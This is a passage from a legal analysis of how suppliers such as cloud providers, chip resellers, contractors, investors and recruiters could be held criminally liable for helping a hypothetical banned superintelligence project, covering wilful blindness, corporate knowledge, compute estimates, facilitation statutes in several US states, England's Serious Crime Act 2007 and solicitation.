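Providers design their systems so that staff cannot normally inspect a customer's code and data. Their terms generally let staff look only with the customer's permission, to keep the machines working, or when the law compels it. Providers typically log which employee looked and when, and a prosecutor would ask for that log early. If the log shows that an engineer opened the developer's files on day 12, the provider could hardly claim that none of its staff had seen them before day 20.

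What a provider can see also depends on what it sells. A company that rents out bare machines doesn't control the software on them and sees little more than meter readings and network records. If the provider's own software schedules the jobs, the provider may also see job names and error messages. Support tickets can reveal more than meter readings. A customer that ordered chips for drug simulation and then asks why its language model keeps crashing in training has shown the provider that the purpose on its order form was wrong.

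Without such a ticket, the provider has to infer the type of work from how the chips are used. In 2024, a training run for a leading model typically used tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate. The chips typically exchanged data in regular patterns and had little contact with the internet. Researchers have trained software to recognise patterns like these. According to *Governing Through the Cloud*, one classifier distinguished AI jobs of ten different designs with 95 per cent accuracy, using data from an MIT computing centre. But researchers had mostly run the jobs themselves, on less varied hardware than a commercial provider would have.

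*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) tests whether a chip's power draw alone can show what kind of work it is doing. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded the power draw of one Nvidia H200 chip while it ran 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. From five-second recordings, their classifier separated training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even on models absent from its training data. But they used a special probe that took ten million readings a second, and ordinary data-centre meters are far slower. The result is therefore better evidence of what a provider could find out with new equipment than of what any provider knows today.

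Even a classifier that identifies training runs with 97 per cent accuracy could produce many false alarms. Suppose a provider has 1,000 large jobs running, 20 of which are training runs, and the classifier is wrong about 3 per cent of each group. It would flag about 19 of the training runs and 29 of the other jobs, so most of the alarms would be false. A manager who ignored an alarm would therefore not necessarily have ignored a probable training run. Customers may also disguise their workloads, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that a job is not a training run.

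The provider cannot use any of these methods to find out what the model can do. That requires testing the model, and normally only the developer has access to it.

### Counting the operations

A provider can estimate the size of a training run much more easily than it can tell what the run will produce. A modern AI chip performs about 10^15 operations a second at full speed, but in training it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 35 per cent utilisation, 10,000 chips together perform 3.5 × 10^18 operations a second and would need about 33 days to reach 10^25 operations. That is roughly 8 million chip-hours, and the provider can look up a customer's chip-hours in its billing records.

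The estimate depends on the assumptions. *Governing Through the Cloud* estimates that a run of 10^26 operations would take about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34 per cent utilisation. At that rate, 10^25 operations would take 13 million chip-hours, or 54 days on 10,000 chips. Nearly all the difference from the earlier estimate comes from assuming a lower speed for each chip. Two competent engineers could therefore disagree by three weeks about when a customer crossed the threshold, but both would agree that 10,000 chips could not have done it in the first eleven days, even at full speed.

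The provider also has to know that the chips worked on one job. A customer could use the same 10,000 chips for 90 days to train ten models, each on 1,000 chips. At 35 per cent utilisation, each model would take about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold, and the bill would be the same. Traffic between the machines would help distinguish ten small runs from one large one.

In the invented case, the provider could have made its estimate of 3 × 10^25 before the run began, because it knew how many chips the customer wanted and for how long. That figure would be central under the American bill's pause, but it is only weak evidence under the fictional statute.

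Many lawful models are that big. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 operations, in a list that stops around mid-2025. It could not rule out another 22. The developers include Mistral in France and the Saudi oil company Aramco. The invented run falls between Epoch's estimates for GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25. The count is approximate because Epoch estimated many of the figures from test scores, a method that is off by a factor of about two on average. But none of the listed models exceeds people across most domains, so a director who knew only that a customer had crossed 10^25 would have had little reason to think the customer was building a model that did.

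Runs of this size will also become more common. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects a median of about 30 notable models above 10^26 operations by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. If that is roughly right, a run of 3 × 10^25 operations will soon look small by comparison.

The size of the computation is better evidence that the customer lied. Epoch searched for biology models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and found no disclosed examples, so a drug company training one would have been very unusual. The customer could still have been running ordinary physical simulations, which also use these chips, but the engineer's discovery on day 20 made that hard to believe.

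### Wilful blindness

The leading American case on wilful blindness involved a patent that SEB, a French company, held on a deep fryer whose outside stayed cool. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, bought one of SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, with no American patent markings on it, and copied everything except the cosmetic features. It then hired an American lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. He found no problem, and Pentalpha sold its fryers to a company that resold them in the United States.

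In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that Pentalpha was liable for inducing patent infringement only if it knew that the sales infringed a patent or was wilfully blind to the infringement. Under the Court's test, a defendant is wilfully blind if it believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha lost, largely because it had withheld information from its own lawyer. The suit was civil, but the Court took the doctrine from criminal law, and criminal courts have since used the same test.

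The cloud provider's sales director clearly took a deliberate action when he told the engineer to stop looking. It is much less clear whether he believed the customer was probably building superintelligence. The prosecutor would say that the order form was false, that the engineer had mentioned the ban, and that a man who expected an innocent answer would have let the engineer ask. The defence could point to the dozens of lawful models of similar size. Customers also have honest reasons for secrecy, especially from cloud companies that build AI themselves, and the director may have thought his engineer was prying into confidential work.

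A state that follows the Model Penal Code might not require a deliberate act. Under section 2.02(7), a person knows a fact if he is aware of a high probability that it exists, unless he actually believes that it does not. The director could be guilty under this rule even if he never replied to the email. But the Code's commentary limits the rule to existing facts and excludes the future results of a person's conduct. If a court treats "superintelligent" as a result of the training, the prosecutor will have to show that the director was practically certain the system would be superintelligent. She would do better to argue that he closed his eyes to the developer's plan, which already existed on day 20.

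Courts have not put a percentage on "high probability". Where the doctrine requires some effort to avoid the truth, they enforce that requirement, as in the landlord's case, *Giovanetti*. Wilful blindness substitutes only for knowledge, so a court applying Hand's test would still need evidence of purpose.

### What a company knows

A company has no mind of its own, so American courts generally attribute to it what its employees learn in the course of their work. This rule is harder to apply when each employee knows only some of the relevant facts.

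In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court in Boston upheld a bank's conviction for failing to report cash withdrawals, reasoning that companies divide knowledge into small pieces and that a company knows the sum of those pieces. A customer had made 31 cash withdrawals of more than $10,000, each time by presenting several cheques for smaller amounts. Federal law required the bank to report cash transactions over $10,000. The trial judge told the jury to add up what the employees knew, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rules and a colleague knew another, the bank knew both.

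Other courts have been less willing to combine employees' knowledge. In 2010, the federal appeals court in Washington threw out a civil fraud verdict against the contractor Science Applications International Corporation, because the jury could have put together information that different employees innocently held to find that the company knew its claims were false. Some lawyers also read the Boston decision narrowly, as a case about a bank that had shown flagrant indifference to its reporting duties.

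The doctrine would help a prosecutor show that the cloud provider knew about the training run. The billing clerk knew about the 10,000 chips, a network technician knew how they were connected, the account manager had the order form, and the engineer recognised the pattern. Together, these facts show that the customer was secretly training a large language model, but not that the model would be superintelligent, because none of the employees knew anything about its abilities.

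Combining employees' states of mind would be more contentious. Suppose the engineer firmly believed the project was illegal but wanted to ask the customer, while the director had no view and just disliked trouble. The engineer would have had the belief that *Global-Tech* requires, and the director would have taken the deliberate action it also requires. A prosecutor could cite *Bank of New England* to argue that the provider did both. The Washington court's reasoning suggests that this would convict a company of a state of mind that nobody in it had, and I think that is the better view.

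A power log that no employee has opened shows only what the provider could have learned, not what it knew. But if a manager had switched off the alerts for one customer, a jury could treat that as a deliberate action to avoid learning the truth.

English law makes it harder to convict a large company. Under the traditional rule, from *Tesco v Nattrass* (1972), a company has only the state of mind of the few people who direct it. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 lets courts attribute a senior manager's economic crimes to the company, and the government has since moved to extend that rule to other offences. The provider's sales director might count as a senior manager but probably not as one of the people who direct the company. English judges have also refused to combine the faults of several employees to convict a company. After a train crash at Southall killed seven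 people in 1997, the Court of Appeal held that the train company could not be guilty of manslaughter by gross negligence unless an identifiable person was also guilty of it.

### Warnings from a regulator

A letter from a regulator can establish when a provider learned that a customer's project might be illegal. If it names the customer and explains why officials think the project is illegal, the provider's managers can hardly claim later that the possibility never occurred to them. This is why the Bureau of Narcotics' warning helped convict Direct Sales. A general notice that some drug-discovery firms are fronts for AI projects would prove much less, because a provider could read it and still not know which of its customers was lying. Even a specific letter is not conclusive, because regulators make mistakes and a manager who honestly believed the customer's denial would not have known about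 the crime.

A proposal in the UK Parliament could give suppliers much stronger notice. Alex Sobel's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* would let ministers order a data centre to shut down in an AI emergency. An operator that received such an order and kept a customer's machines running would struggle to claim it did not know of the emergency, though the order might not reveal which customer had caused it. The Commons did not consider the amendment in the first half of 2026.

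### Customer-identification rules

Banks must check who their customers are, and the American government has tried to impose a similar duty on cloud providers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024) announced the plan in January 2024. The rule would have given providers a year to set up a customer-identification programme and required them to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks, according to Mondaq (2024). President Trump revoked the executive order behind the reporting requirement in January 2025, but an older order on identifying foreign cloud customers remained. The Commerce Department appears never to have issued a final rule.

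Attention has since moved to Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026). The bill would let the Commerce Department control foreigners' use of American chips over a network as it controls exports. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Remote Access Security Act* (2026) covers access on a "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis", but it does not lower the state of mind required for criminal liability, so a merely careless provider would not face prison. The Senate had not passed the bill by mid-November, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia's New 50% China Rule*, and it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January.

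The bureau issued its own rule on remote access without waiting for the Senate. The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It targets data centres abroad that provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in Macau, China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 750 chips of the speed used in the arithmetic above. The rule may face a challenge in court. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) pointed out that the bureau had previously advised that its export rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

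The rule's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so a prosecutor or regulator would not also need to show that the supplier deliberately avoided learning the facts. The bureau also expects suppliers to keep records of the data centre's checks on its customers. If the data centre cannot or will not provide enough information, the supplier has to resolve that warning sign before going ahead, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

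If an ASI ban required compute providers to question their customers, a jury could infer more from a failure to ask. A provider with no duty to ask may simply be incurious, but if it skips a required question for one customer, a jury can infer that it was afraid of the answer. An employee who forgot to ask would still be only negligent. The records could also protect an honest provider, since a plausible answer that someone checked and filed is good evidence that the company believed it.

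Identification rules mainly establish who the customer is. The developer in the invented case is a real company with a real founder, so it would have passed an ordinary identity check. The provider would have learned more by asking what the chips were for, comparing the answer with the pattern of use, and asking again when the two did not match.

The wording of the forms could also mislead a jury. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) uses "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" as the official name for advanced AI chips, so honest suppliers will soon have many documents that contain the words "super intelligence". Those words should count for little as evidence that a supplier knew about a banned project, because they refer to a class of chips that many companies use for ordinary AI.

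### The date on which each supplier knew

The cloud provider did not know about the crime when it signed the contract, although it could already estimate the size of the run. Day 20 is the earliest date by which a prosecutor could plausibly argue that it knew. Her argument for that date depends more on the director's reply than on the engineer's evidence, which showed that the customer had lied but not what the model would be able to do. She would look for other messages the director sent that week. A message telling a colleague what he thought the customer was really doing might decide the case.

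If the jury is not convinced that the provider knew by day 20, later events add little evidence of knowledge. The run passes 10^25 operations on about day 29 at the utilisation assumed in the case, but this gives no new information about the product. The request for faster connections in week five suggests one very large job, which the engineer had already found. The provider might then not have known until the government evaluators published their findings, after the training was over.

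The chip reseller did not know before it shipped the order that the chips were for a superintelligence project. The clerk did not suspect anything, so he could not have been wilfully blind. Even a careful clerk would have learned little from calculating the chips' computing capacity, because 400 chips at 35 per cent utilisation would need more than two years to reach 10^25 operations. The order made no sense for an accounting department, but it did not look like a superintelligence project. Combining what everyone at the company knew would not help the prosecutor either, since no one knew more than the clerk.

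The contractor knew from the phone call in the second month, but the prosecutor would have to prove what the developer's head of training said in it. Without a recording, she would need his testimony, and the defence would remind the jury that he probably hoped for a shorter sentence. The prosecutor might look for messages that the contractor sent to her staff after the call. The prosecutor could also argue that the company knew earlier because its 60 graders had been reading the model's answers, but impressive answers to selected questions are weak evidence of superintelligence.

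The recruiter's pitch to all six researchers shows that he knew what the project was before he approached the first one. The two who refused would be especially good witnesses because they committed no crime and so have no reason to trade testimony for leniency.

The investor's date is uncertain, and the prosecutor may be unable to obtain the best evidence, her lawyer's written warning. Communications between a client and a lawyer are normally confidential even in a criminal trial. The prosecutor could obtain the letter if the investor defended herself by relying on her lawyer's advice, or if she had used the lawyer's help to commit the crime. Nothing in the invented facts suggests that she did either. Her lawyer also wrote only of a "serious chance", which sounds more like recklessness than awareness of a high probability. She did not ask the founder what he was building, but a jury would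 need some reason to think that she avoided the question because she expected a bad answer. Her message about getting "past human level" shows only what she hoped for. Unless the founder told her more, the prosecutor probably could not prove that she knew.

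## Charging criminal facilitation when purpose cannot be proved

A prosecutor may have good evidence that a supplier knew about a banned project but no evidence that it wanted the project to succeed. She would then lose an accomplice case in a court that applies Hand's test. A few American states and territories let her instead charge criminal facilitation, a lesser offence that does not require purpose.

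The drafters of these laws had sellers in mind. Guam modelled its offence on New York's, and the comment in *Criminal Facilitation Established and Punished* gives the classic example of someone who supplies yeast and sugar to a known moonshiner, citing *Falcone*. Guam's accomplice rule requires purpose. The comment explains that a mere supplier would therefore not be an accomplice, but that facilitation, which carries a lighter penalty, would cover him.

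These offences apply to a state's own crimes. New York's Penal Law defines an offence as conduct punishable under state or local law, so a New York prosecutor probably could not charge someone with facilitating a breach of a federal ban. The discussion of state law below therefore assumes that the state has passed its own ban on knowingly developing ASI, with the same 20-year maximum sentence as the American bill.

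### What New York requires

The basic offence under Article 115 of New York's Penal Law is facilitation in the fourth degree. The prosecutor must prove that the supplier believed he was probably aiding someone who intended to commit a crime, that his conduct gave that person the means or opportunity to commit it, and that the conduct in fact helped that person commit a felony.

The belief must be the supplier's own. A clerk who never thinks about an order has no belief about it, however obvious the truth would have been to someone else. But the belief can fall well short of knowledge. The article does not define "probable", which ordinarily means more likely than not, so a director who puts the chance of a crime at 60 per cent would meet that standard. The prosecutor does not have to prove that the director took steps to avoid the truth, which *Global-Tech* requires for wilful blindness.

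It is also unclear whether the supplier must believe that the crime is a felony. The text uses "a crime" for what the person being helped intends and "a felony" for what the help in fact aids. Suppose the state also made it a misdemeanour to hide a large training run from inspectors. A provider that suspected its customer of only this might be guilty of facilitation if the customer was really building ASI. The provider's lawyer would reply that the help must provide the means for the crime the provider suspected, and that this crime should match the one committed.

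The supplier must provide means or opportunity, so encouragement is not enough. Chips, graders and money count as means, but an enthusiastic message from an investor does not. In *People v. Gordon* (1973), New York's highest court set aside the facilitation conviction of a man who had pointed an undercover officer towards a drug seller. Brokers and others who only make introductions, for example by telling a developer which data centre has spare capacity, could cite that case.

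New York's facilitation law requires that the defendant actually aided the crime, which helps a supplier whose goods never reached the project or were never used. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, a person who wants the crime to happen can be guilty as an accomplice just for trying to help. Facilitation also requires that someone commit the felony, but an attempted felony is usually a felony too, so a prosecutor might argue that helping with the attempt is enough.

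*Article 115* removes several defences that a supplier might otherwise raise. It is no defence that nobody has prosecuted the developer, that a jury has acquitted him, or that he lacked the state of mind for the felony. If a founder is acquitted because he did not realise how capable his system would be, his supplier could still face trial. The prosecutor would then have the awkward task of proving that the supplier thought the founder intended a crime, after another jury had doubted that he did.

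Two of the offence's four degrees concern adults who help children under sixteen, so an AI supplier would face the fourth degree or the second, depending on how the legislature grades the ban. Fourth-degree facilitation is a class A misdemeanour. It carries up to a year in jail, up to three years' probation and a fine, according to a law firm's guide, *NY Penal Law § 115.00*. Second-degree facilitation is a class C felony with a maximum of 15 years. It applies if the supplier believed that the developer probably intended a class A felony, the category that includes murder, and the developer committed it. Breaking a ban with a 20-year maximum would most naturally be a class B felony, so facilitating it would be a misdemeanour.

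The article also bars a conviction based on the testimony of the person who committed the felony unless other evidence "tends to connect the defendant with such facilitation". New York requires similar support for accomplice testimony generally, as a decision excerpted by the New York Appellate Digest explains, so the rule gives defendants less extra protection than it appears to. In the invented example, the case against the contractor depends on what the developer's head of training told her by phone. Her invoices would connect her with the project, but she would argue that they show only an ordinary business relationship and that only his testimony connects her with a crime.

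A New York prosecutor who wants the jury to be able to consider facilitation should charge it in the indictment alongside the main offence. In *People v. Glover* (1982), the state's highest court held that facilitation is not a lesser offence automatically contained in the main charge, so she cannot ask for it later if the evidence of purpose proves weak.

### Arizona, Kentucky and North Dakota

Arizona, Kentucky and North Dakota require the supplier to know about the other person's crime, so their offences are narrower than New York's in that respect. The three states differ on whether the crime must actually be committed.

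| State | State of mind | Must the crime happen? | Grade for helping with the gravest felonies | Grade for helping with other felonies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York | Belief that the person aided probably intends a crime | Yes | Class C felony | Class A misdemeanour |
| Arizona | Knowledge | The text does not require it | Class 5 or class 6 felony | Misdemeanour |
| Kentucky | Knowledge | Yes | Class D felony | Class A misdemeanour |
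| North Dakota | Knowledge | Yes, or a similar or related felony | Class C felony | Class A misdemeanour |

The Arizona Legislature's *Facilitation; classification* covers anyone who knows that another person is committing or intends to commit an offence and knowingly provides the means or opportunity for it. It omits the words "in fact aids", which appear in the New York and Kentucky statutes. Arizona also places the offence in a chapter on preparatory crimes, alongside attempt and conspiracy. A supplier could therefore be guilty there even if the police closed the project before the training run finished.

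Kentucky's facilitation statute, reproduced in Justia's *Criminal facilitation* (2012), requires that the defendant knew of the crime and in fact aided it. In *Perdue v. Commonwealth* (1995), the Kentucky Supreme Court described the typical facilitator as "wholly indifferent" to whether the crime is completed. Lauria, who tolerated his customers as long as they paid, fits this description better than that of an accomplice. Kentucky judges also treat facilitation as a lesser form of complicity, so a jury that doubts the supplier's purpose can convict of facilitation instead of acquitting, if the evidence supports it.

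Kentucky is more lenient than other places toward a supplier who changes his mind. Someone who makes a substantial effort to prevent the crime before it happens is not guilty of facilitation, according to FindLaw's *Criminal facilitation; exemptions*. A cloud provider that learned on day 20 that a developer's project was banned and alerted the police on day 30 could use this exemption, even if its help during those ten days had been useful to the developer.

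In Kentucky, a junior employee could be liable for facilitation even if a ban's list of possible offenders leaves her out. Under FindLaw's *Criminal facilitation; no defense*, a defendant there cannot defend herself by showing that only a particular class of people can commit the main crime and that she doesn't belong to it. That rule would defeat the argument from *Hoskins* that Congress meant to spare those it left off the list. North Dakota, by contrast, exempts anyone whom the main statute expressly or implicitly makes not accountable.

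The North Dakota Legislature's *Criminal Attempt* chapter also requires "substantial assistance", and a court must consider whether the goods or services were readily and lawfully available from others. The caterer who fed the developer's engineers would be safe, and a shop that sold them office computers probably would be too. A provider of 10,000 linked chips would not be safe, because very few firms could have replaced it.

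If a superintelligence ban carried a 20-year sentence, a convicted developer's crime would fall in the most serious categories in Kentucky and North Dakota, and the facilitator could face up to five years in prison. In New York, the same help would carry at most one year.

### The federal offence that Congress did not enact

North Dakota took its wording from the draft code of the National Commission on Reform of Federal Criminal Laws, which included a general offence of facilitation. Congress created the commission in 1966, and it delivered its final report on 7 January 1971, according to the Heritage Foundation's *The Criminal Code Reform Act of 1981 (S.1630)*.

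Courts had to treat a seller who knew about a crime but did not intend it as a full accomplice or let him go. The Brown Commission proposed a facilitation offence to give them a third option. The offence required only knowledge, but the help had to be substantial and somebody had to commit the felony. The commissioners were unsure how far to protect sellers of common goods. Their main text made lawful availability elsewhere one factor in deciding whether the help was substantial, and they offered an alternative that would have made it a complete defence. They also ruled out liability for facilitating an attempt. Since the crime had to happen, they saw no need for a defence for people who helped and then prevented it.

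Under the draft, facilitating a class A felony was a class C felony, and facilitating a lesser felony was a misdemeanour. The commission proposed maximum terms of 30 years for class A, 15 for class B and 7 for class C. A 20-year ASI offence would have fallen between classes A and B, so a supplier would have faced up to seven years if Congress had put the offence in class A and up to one year if it had chosen class B.

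Congress held hearings on the code for years and never passed it. The Heritage Foundation's *The Criminal Code Reform Act of 1981 (S.1630) Part II* lists attempt, conspiracy and solicitation in consecutive sections of the Senate's version, with conspiracy at the number the commission had given to facilitation. Federal law still has no general facilitation offence. A federal prosecutor who cannot prove that a supplier was an accomplice or a conspirator needs a statute covering the particular kind of help, so a federal ASI ban would have to contain its own lesser offence.

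Some federal statutes punish facilitation of a specific crime, and courts have read them cautiously. One makes it a felony to use a telephone to facilitate a drug felony. Salman Abuelhawa phoned his dealer to buy cocaine for his own use, a gram at a time, and prosecutors charged him with facilitating the dealer's sales. In *Abuelhawa v. United States* (2009), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the charge, largely because Congress had made buying small amounts for personal use a misdemeanour and could hardly have meant a phone call to turn it into a felony. A supplier charged under a facilitation clause in an ASI ban would look for similar signs that Congress meant to treat such suppliers leniently.

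### England's offences of encouraging or assisting crime

Before 2008, English law had a different gap. Someone who lent a burglar a crowbar committed no general offence unless the burglar used it or the two had conspired, although urging the burglar to break into a house was incitement even if he stayed at home. The Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, proposed new offences in a 2006 report, and the government based its policy on that report, according to the government's notes on the *Serious Crime Act 2007*.

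The *Serious Crime Act 2007* has three offences of encouraging or assisting crime. Section 44 covers someone who does an act capable of encouraging or assisting an offence and intends to encourage or assist it. Foreseeing that the act would help is not enough to prove this intention. Section 45 covers someone who believes that the offence will be committed and that his act will help. Section 46 covers someone who believes that one or more of several offences will be committed, without knowing which.

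None of the encouraging or assisting offences in the Serious Crime Act 2007 requires anyone to commit the main crime. The defendant's act only has to be capable of encouraging or assisting it. During the riots of August 2011, Jordan Blackshaw created a Facebook event inviting people to cause trouble in Northwich. Only the police came, but he pleaded guilty under the Act, and the Court of Appeal upheld his four-year sentence.

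For the customer's basic conduct, "will be committed" is a more demanding test than New York's "probable". A cloud provider's director who thinks the customer might start training does not believe that it will. But it is enough for him to believe that the crime will happen if certain conditions are met, such as the customer's first tests going well.

Section 47 relaxes the test much further, because the prosecutor need only show that the supplier was reckless about any circumstances or consequences that the main offence requires. Recklessness about whether the developer would have the required guilty state of mind is also enough. Suppose a director is certain that a customer will train its model and thinks there is a one-in-five chance that the result will be superintelligent. He could be guilty under section 45 if taking that risk was unreasonable and "superintelligent" describes a circumstance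 or consequence of the training. The prosecutor would have to prove that he believed the system would be superintelligent only if a court treated "developing ASI" as a single description of conduct.

The Act limits liability along the supply chain. For sections 45 and 46, the prosecutor must disregard offences under the same Part of the Act, so a chip designer who believes that a cloud provider is assisting a banned project does not commit a section 45 offence merely by helping the provider do so. The prosecutor would have to show that the designer's chips were capable of assisting the developer's own crime and that the designer believed they would. The chips' physical capability is easy to show, but the designer's belief is much harder to prove.

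Being abroad gives a supplier less protection. Someone who knows or believes that the crime might take place at least partly in England or Wales can be guilty wherever he was at the time. An American reseller that shipped chips to a London laboratory it knew to be breaking a British ban could be guilty even if it did all its work in Ohio.

The maximum penalty is the same as for the anticipated offence, so under ControlAI's draft a supplier convicted under section 45 could receive life imprisonment even if the project failed. Powers to forfeit property for the anticipated offence also apply to the supplier.

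Section 50 gives the defendant a defence of acting reasonably, which he has to prove. The court considers the seriousness of the anticipated offence, the purpose he claims and any authority he had. The defence would help a provider that reported its customer and kept the machines running at the request of the police. It would probably not help one that kept them running to be paid until the contract ended, because the seriousness of the offence counts against it.

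The most useful case for assessing an AI supplier's liability is *R v Sadique* (2013). Omar Sadique's business sold chemicals, including local anaesthetics, that drug dealers use to bulk out their products. Prosecutors charged him under section 46, saying he believed his customers would supply illegal drugs, though not which class of drug. The Court of Appeal upheld his conviction. Like chips, these chemicals have lawful uses, but a chip vendor with mostly lawful customers would be in a stronger position than Sadique.

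Judges and scholars have severely criticised the drafting. The Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013) called the offences "tortuous", quoting the judgment in *Sadique*. The committee also said they were hard for lawyers to understand, let alone jurors and defendants (quoted in the Law Gazette). According to the Cambridge Faculty of Law (2013), the committee relied heavily on evidence from the law professors John Spencer and Graham Virgo, and recommended reforming or replacing the offences if the number of appeals rose.

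In an earlier appeal in the Sadique prosecution, an English court rejected the argument that section 46 was too uncertain to be law. Defenders of the section can also point out that the gap in the law was real, since the police should be able to arrest someone who supplies a murderer before the murder. But that answers only the objection to punishing help with a crime that never happens. It does not justify giving the indifferent seller the same maximum sentence as his customer, or drafting rules that a company's lawyers struggle to explain to its sales staff.

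### Facilitation in the invented case

The contractor knew about the crime but was indifferent to it, so she is the clearest example of someone who may not be liable as an accomplice but would be liable for facilitation. If the jury believed the head of training about the phone call, the contractor would be guilty of facilitation in Arizona and Kentucky, and in New York if there was enough evidence to corroborate him. In North Dakota she would argue that other firms could have supplied the graders. But they could have done so lawfully only if the developer had deceived them, and it is unclear whether that counts as ready lawful availability. In England section 45 would cover her, though she would probably be an accomplice there anyway.

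The cloud provider's liability depends on what its sales director believed after the engineer's email on day 20. In New York the prosecutor would have to show that he thought the customer was probably breaking the ban. His order to stop looking would help prove this, and she would not have to prove that he wanted the model to succeed. He could still say he assumed the customer was secretly training an ordinary language model, as many companies lawfully do. Kentucky requires knowledge, which would be harder to prove. In England his best argument would be that he had no idea the customer might be building ASI, because if he saw that risk and ignored it, recklessness about the result might be enough.

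The reseller's clerk, who did not think about the order, commits no facilitation offence in any of these places. If the buyer had told him the truth, he would be guilty in New York as long as the developer used the 400 chips on the project. He would not be guilty under a purpose test. He would have a fair chance of acquittal in North Dakota, where a jury could decide that 400 chips available from many shops were not substantial assistance to a run on 10,000 chips.

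The investor's $50 million was plainly a means of committing the crime. Her lawyer had warned of a "serious chance" of a breach, which could mean a 30 per cent risk or a 70 per cent one, so the parties would dispute whether she met the "believing it probable" requirement. The recruiter wanted the project to succeed, so a prosecutor would charge him as an accomplice. In Kentucky, the judge might not even be able to offer the jury facilitation as an alternative, because the recruiter was not indifferent.

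If the run had produced only an ordinary chatbot, the contractor's liability would depend on how each state treats helping with an attempt. All four states, unlike the federal government, have a general attempt offence, so the founder could be guilty of attempting to break a state ban even if the ban had no attempt clause. A prosecutor in New York or Kentucky could argue that the contractor had aided that attempt, but neither state's facilitation offence mentions attempts, and a court might hold that the founder had to complete the main crime. The contractor would not be guilty of facilitation in North Dakota, where the offence does not cover attempts. Arizona could charge her without relying on the attempt, because she knew what the founder intended and gave him the means. England could too, and she would face the same maximum sentence as if the project had succeeded.

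### Would a misdemeanour deter a cloud company?

After day 20, the cloud provider in the invented case had 70 days left on its contract, worth about $50 million at $3 per chip-hour. New York's ordinary maximum fine for a company convicted of a class A misdemeanour is $5,000, but a court can instead fine the company up to twice its gain from the offence. If that gain is the money the company received after the director formed the necessary belief, the fine could reach about $100 million.

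The misdemeanour grade also makes the company easier to convict. In New York, a company is generally guilty of a felony only if a senior manager committed, authorised or recklessly tolerated it. It is guilty of a misdemeanour if any employee commits it within the scope of the job and on the company's behalf. If the reseller's clerk knew what the chips were for and shipped them, the reseller could be guilty of fourth-degree facilitation even if no senior manager was involved.

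The director may be easier to deter than his employer. He would share little of the $50 million, and a year in jail is a serious prospect for someone who never expected to go there. Prosecutors have less reason to bring a misdemeanour case, however, because against a large company it takes as many engineers and expert witnesses as a felony case and leads to a much smaller sentence. They also have less time to bring it. New York generally allows two years to start a misdemeanour prosecution and five for most felonies, and government evaluators might take much of the two years to decide whether the system was superintelligent.

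### Is "probable" fair to a seller of general-purpose goods?

A company that sells to thousands of customers will suspect some of them, and many of its suspicions will be wrong. Suppose a provider thinks each of ten customers is 60 per cent likely to be running a banned project. If its estimates are accurate, about four of them are innocent. Under New York's standard, the provider would have to turn away all ten to be safe from liability, unless it learned something that lowered its estimates. Under a standard of practical certainty, it could keep serving all ten, including the six or so that were breaking the law.

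The case for accepting this drawback is stronger if the ban prevents a catastrophe, and also if the penalty is small. New York's fourth-degree offence is defensible because it requires a less culpable state of mind but carries a low penalty. The second-degree offence is harder to defend because, if the legislature put ASI development in the same class as murder, a sales manager who thought a crime was just more likely than not could face 15 years. The Brown Commission's requirements of knowledge and substantial help would protect him better. So would a reasonableness defence, though under the English version he would have to prove it.

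The New York standard also gives companies a reason to discourage employees from writing down their doubts. An engineer's email estimating that a customer is "probably" breaking the ban could become the main evidence against his employer. Any test based on the seller's beliefs has this problem, but it is worse when a moderate suspicion is enough to convict.

A provider can sometimes keep a customer without risking prosecution by asking what the chips are for. If the answer honestly persuades its staff that a crime is unlikely, they no longer have the belief that New York requires. This works best with customers who can show their code or let an outsider test the model. But an honest drug company with a valuable secret may refuse both, as would the developer in the invented case.

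## Charging funders, customers and recruiters with solicitation

In the invented case, two of the six researchers turned the recruiter down. They did nothing for the project, so neither accomplice liability nor facilitation covers his approaches to them. But he asked them to commit a serious crime, and in most American states that request is itself a crime.

### From request to conviction

Before the Model Penal Code, most states punished solicitation only for particular crimes, such as murder and prostitution, according to the treatise chapter *General Principles*. Section 5.02 of the Code (American Law Institute, *Model Penal Code*, 1985) created a general offence of solicitation, and most states now have one. It covers anyone who "commands, encourages or requests" that another person engage in specific criminal conduct, with the purpose of promoting or facilitating the crime.

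The request does not have to persuade anyone. The commentary to the Hawaii State Legislature's *Criminal Solicitation* statute treats the solicitor's influence as irrelevant, citing a Hawaiian case from 1894. An investor who urges a founder to break the ban can therefore be guilty even if the founder had already decided to break it. Under the Code, the message does not have to arrive, so an email that lands in the founder's spam folder is enough.

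The request must be for specific conduct. "Somebody should build superintelligence" is too vague, but "join us in March to train this model" is probably specific enough if both people know what the model is meant to be. Asking someone to help with the crime also counts, because the definition of solicitation includes requests for conduct that would make the other person an accomplice.

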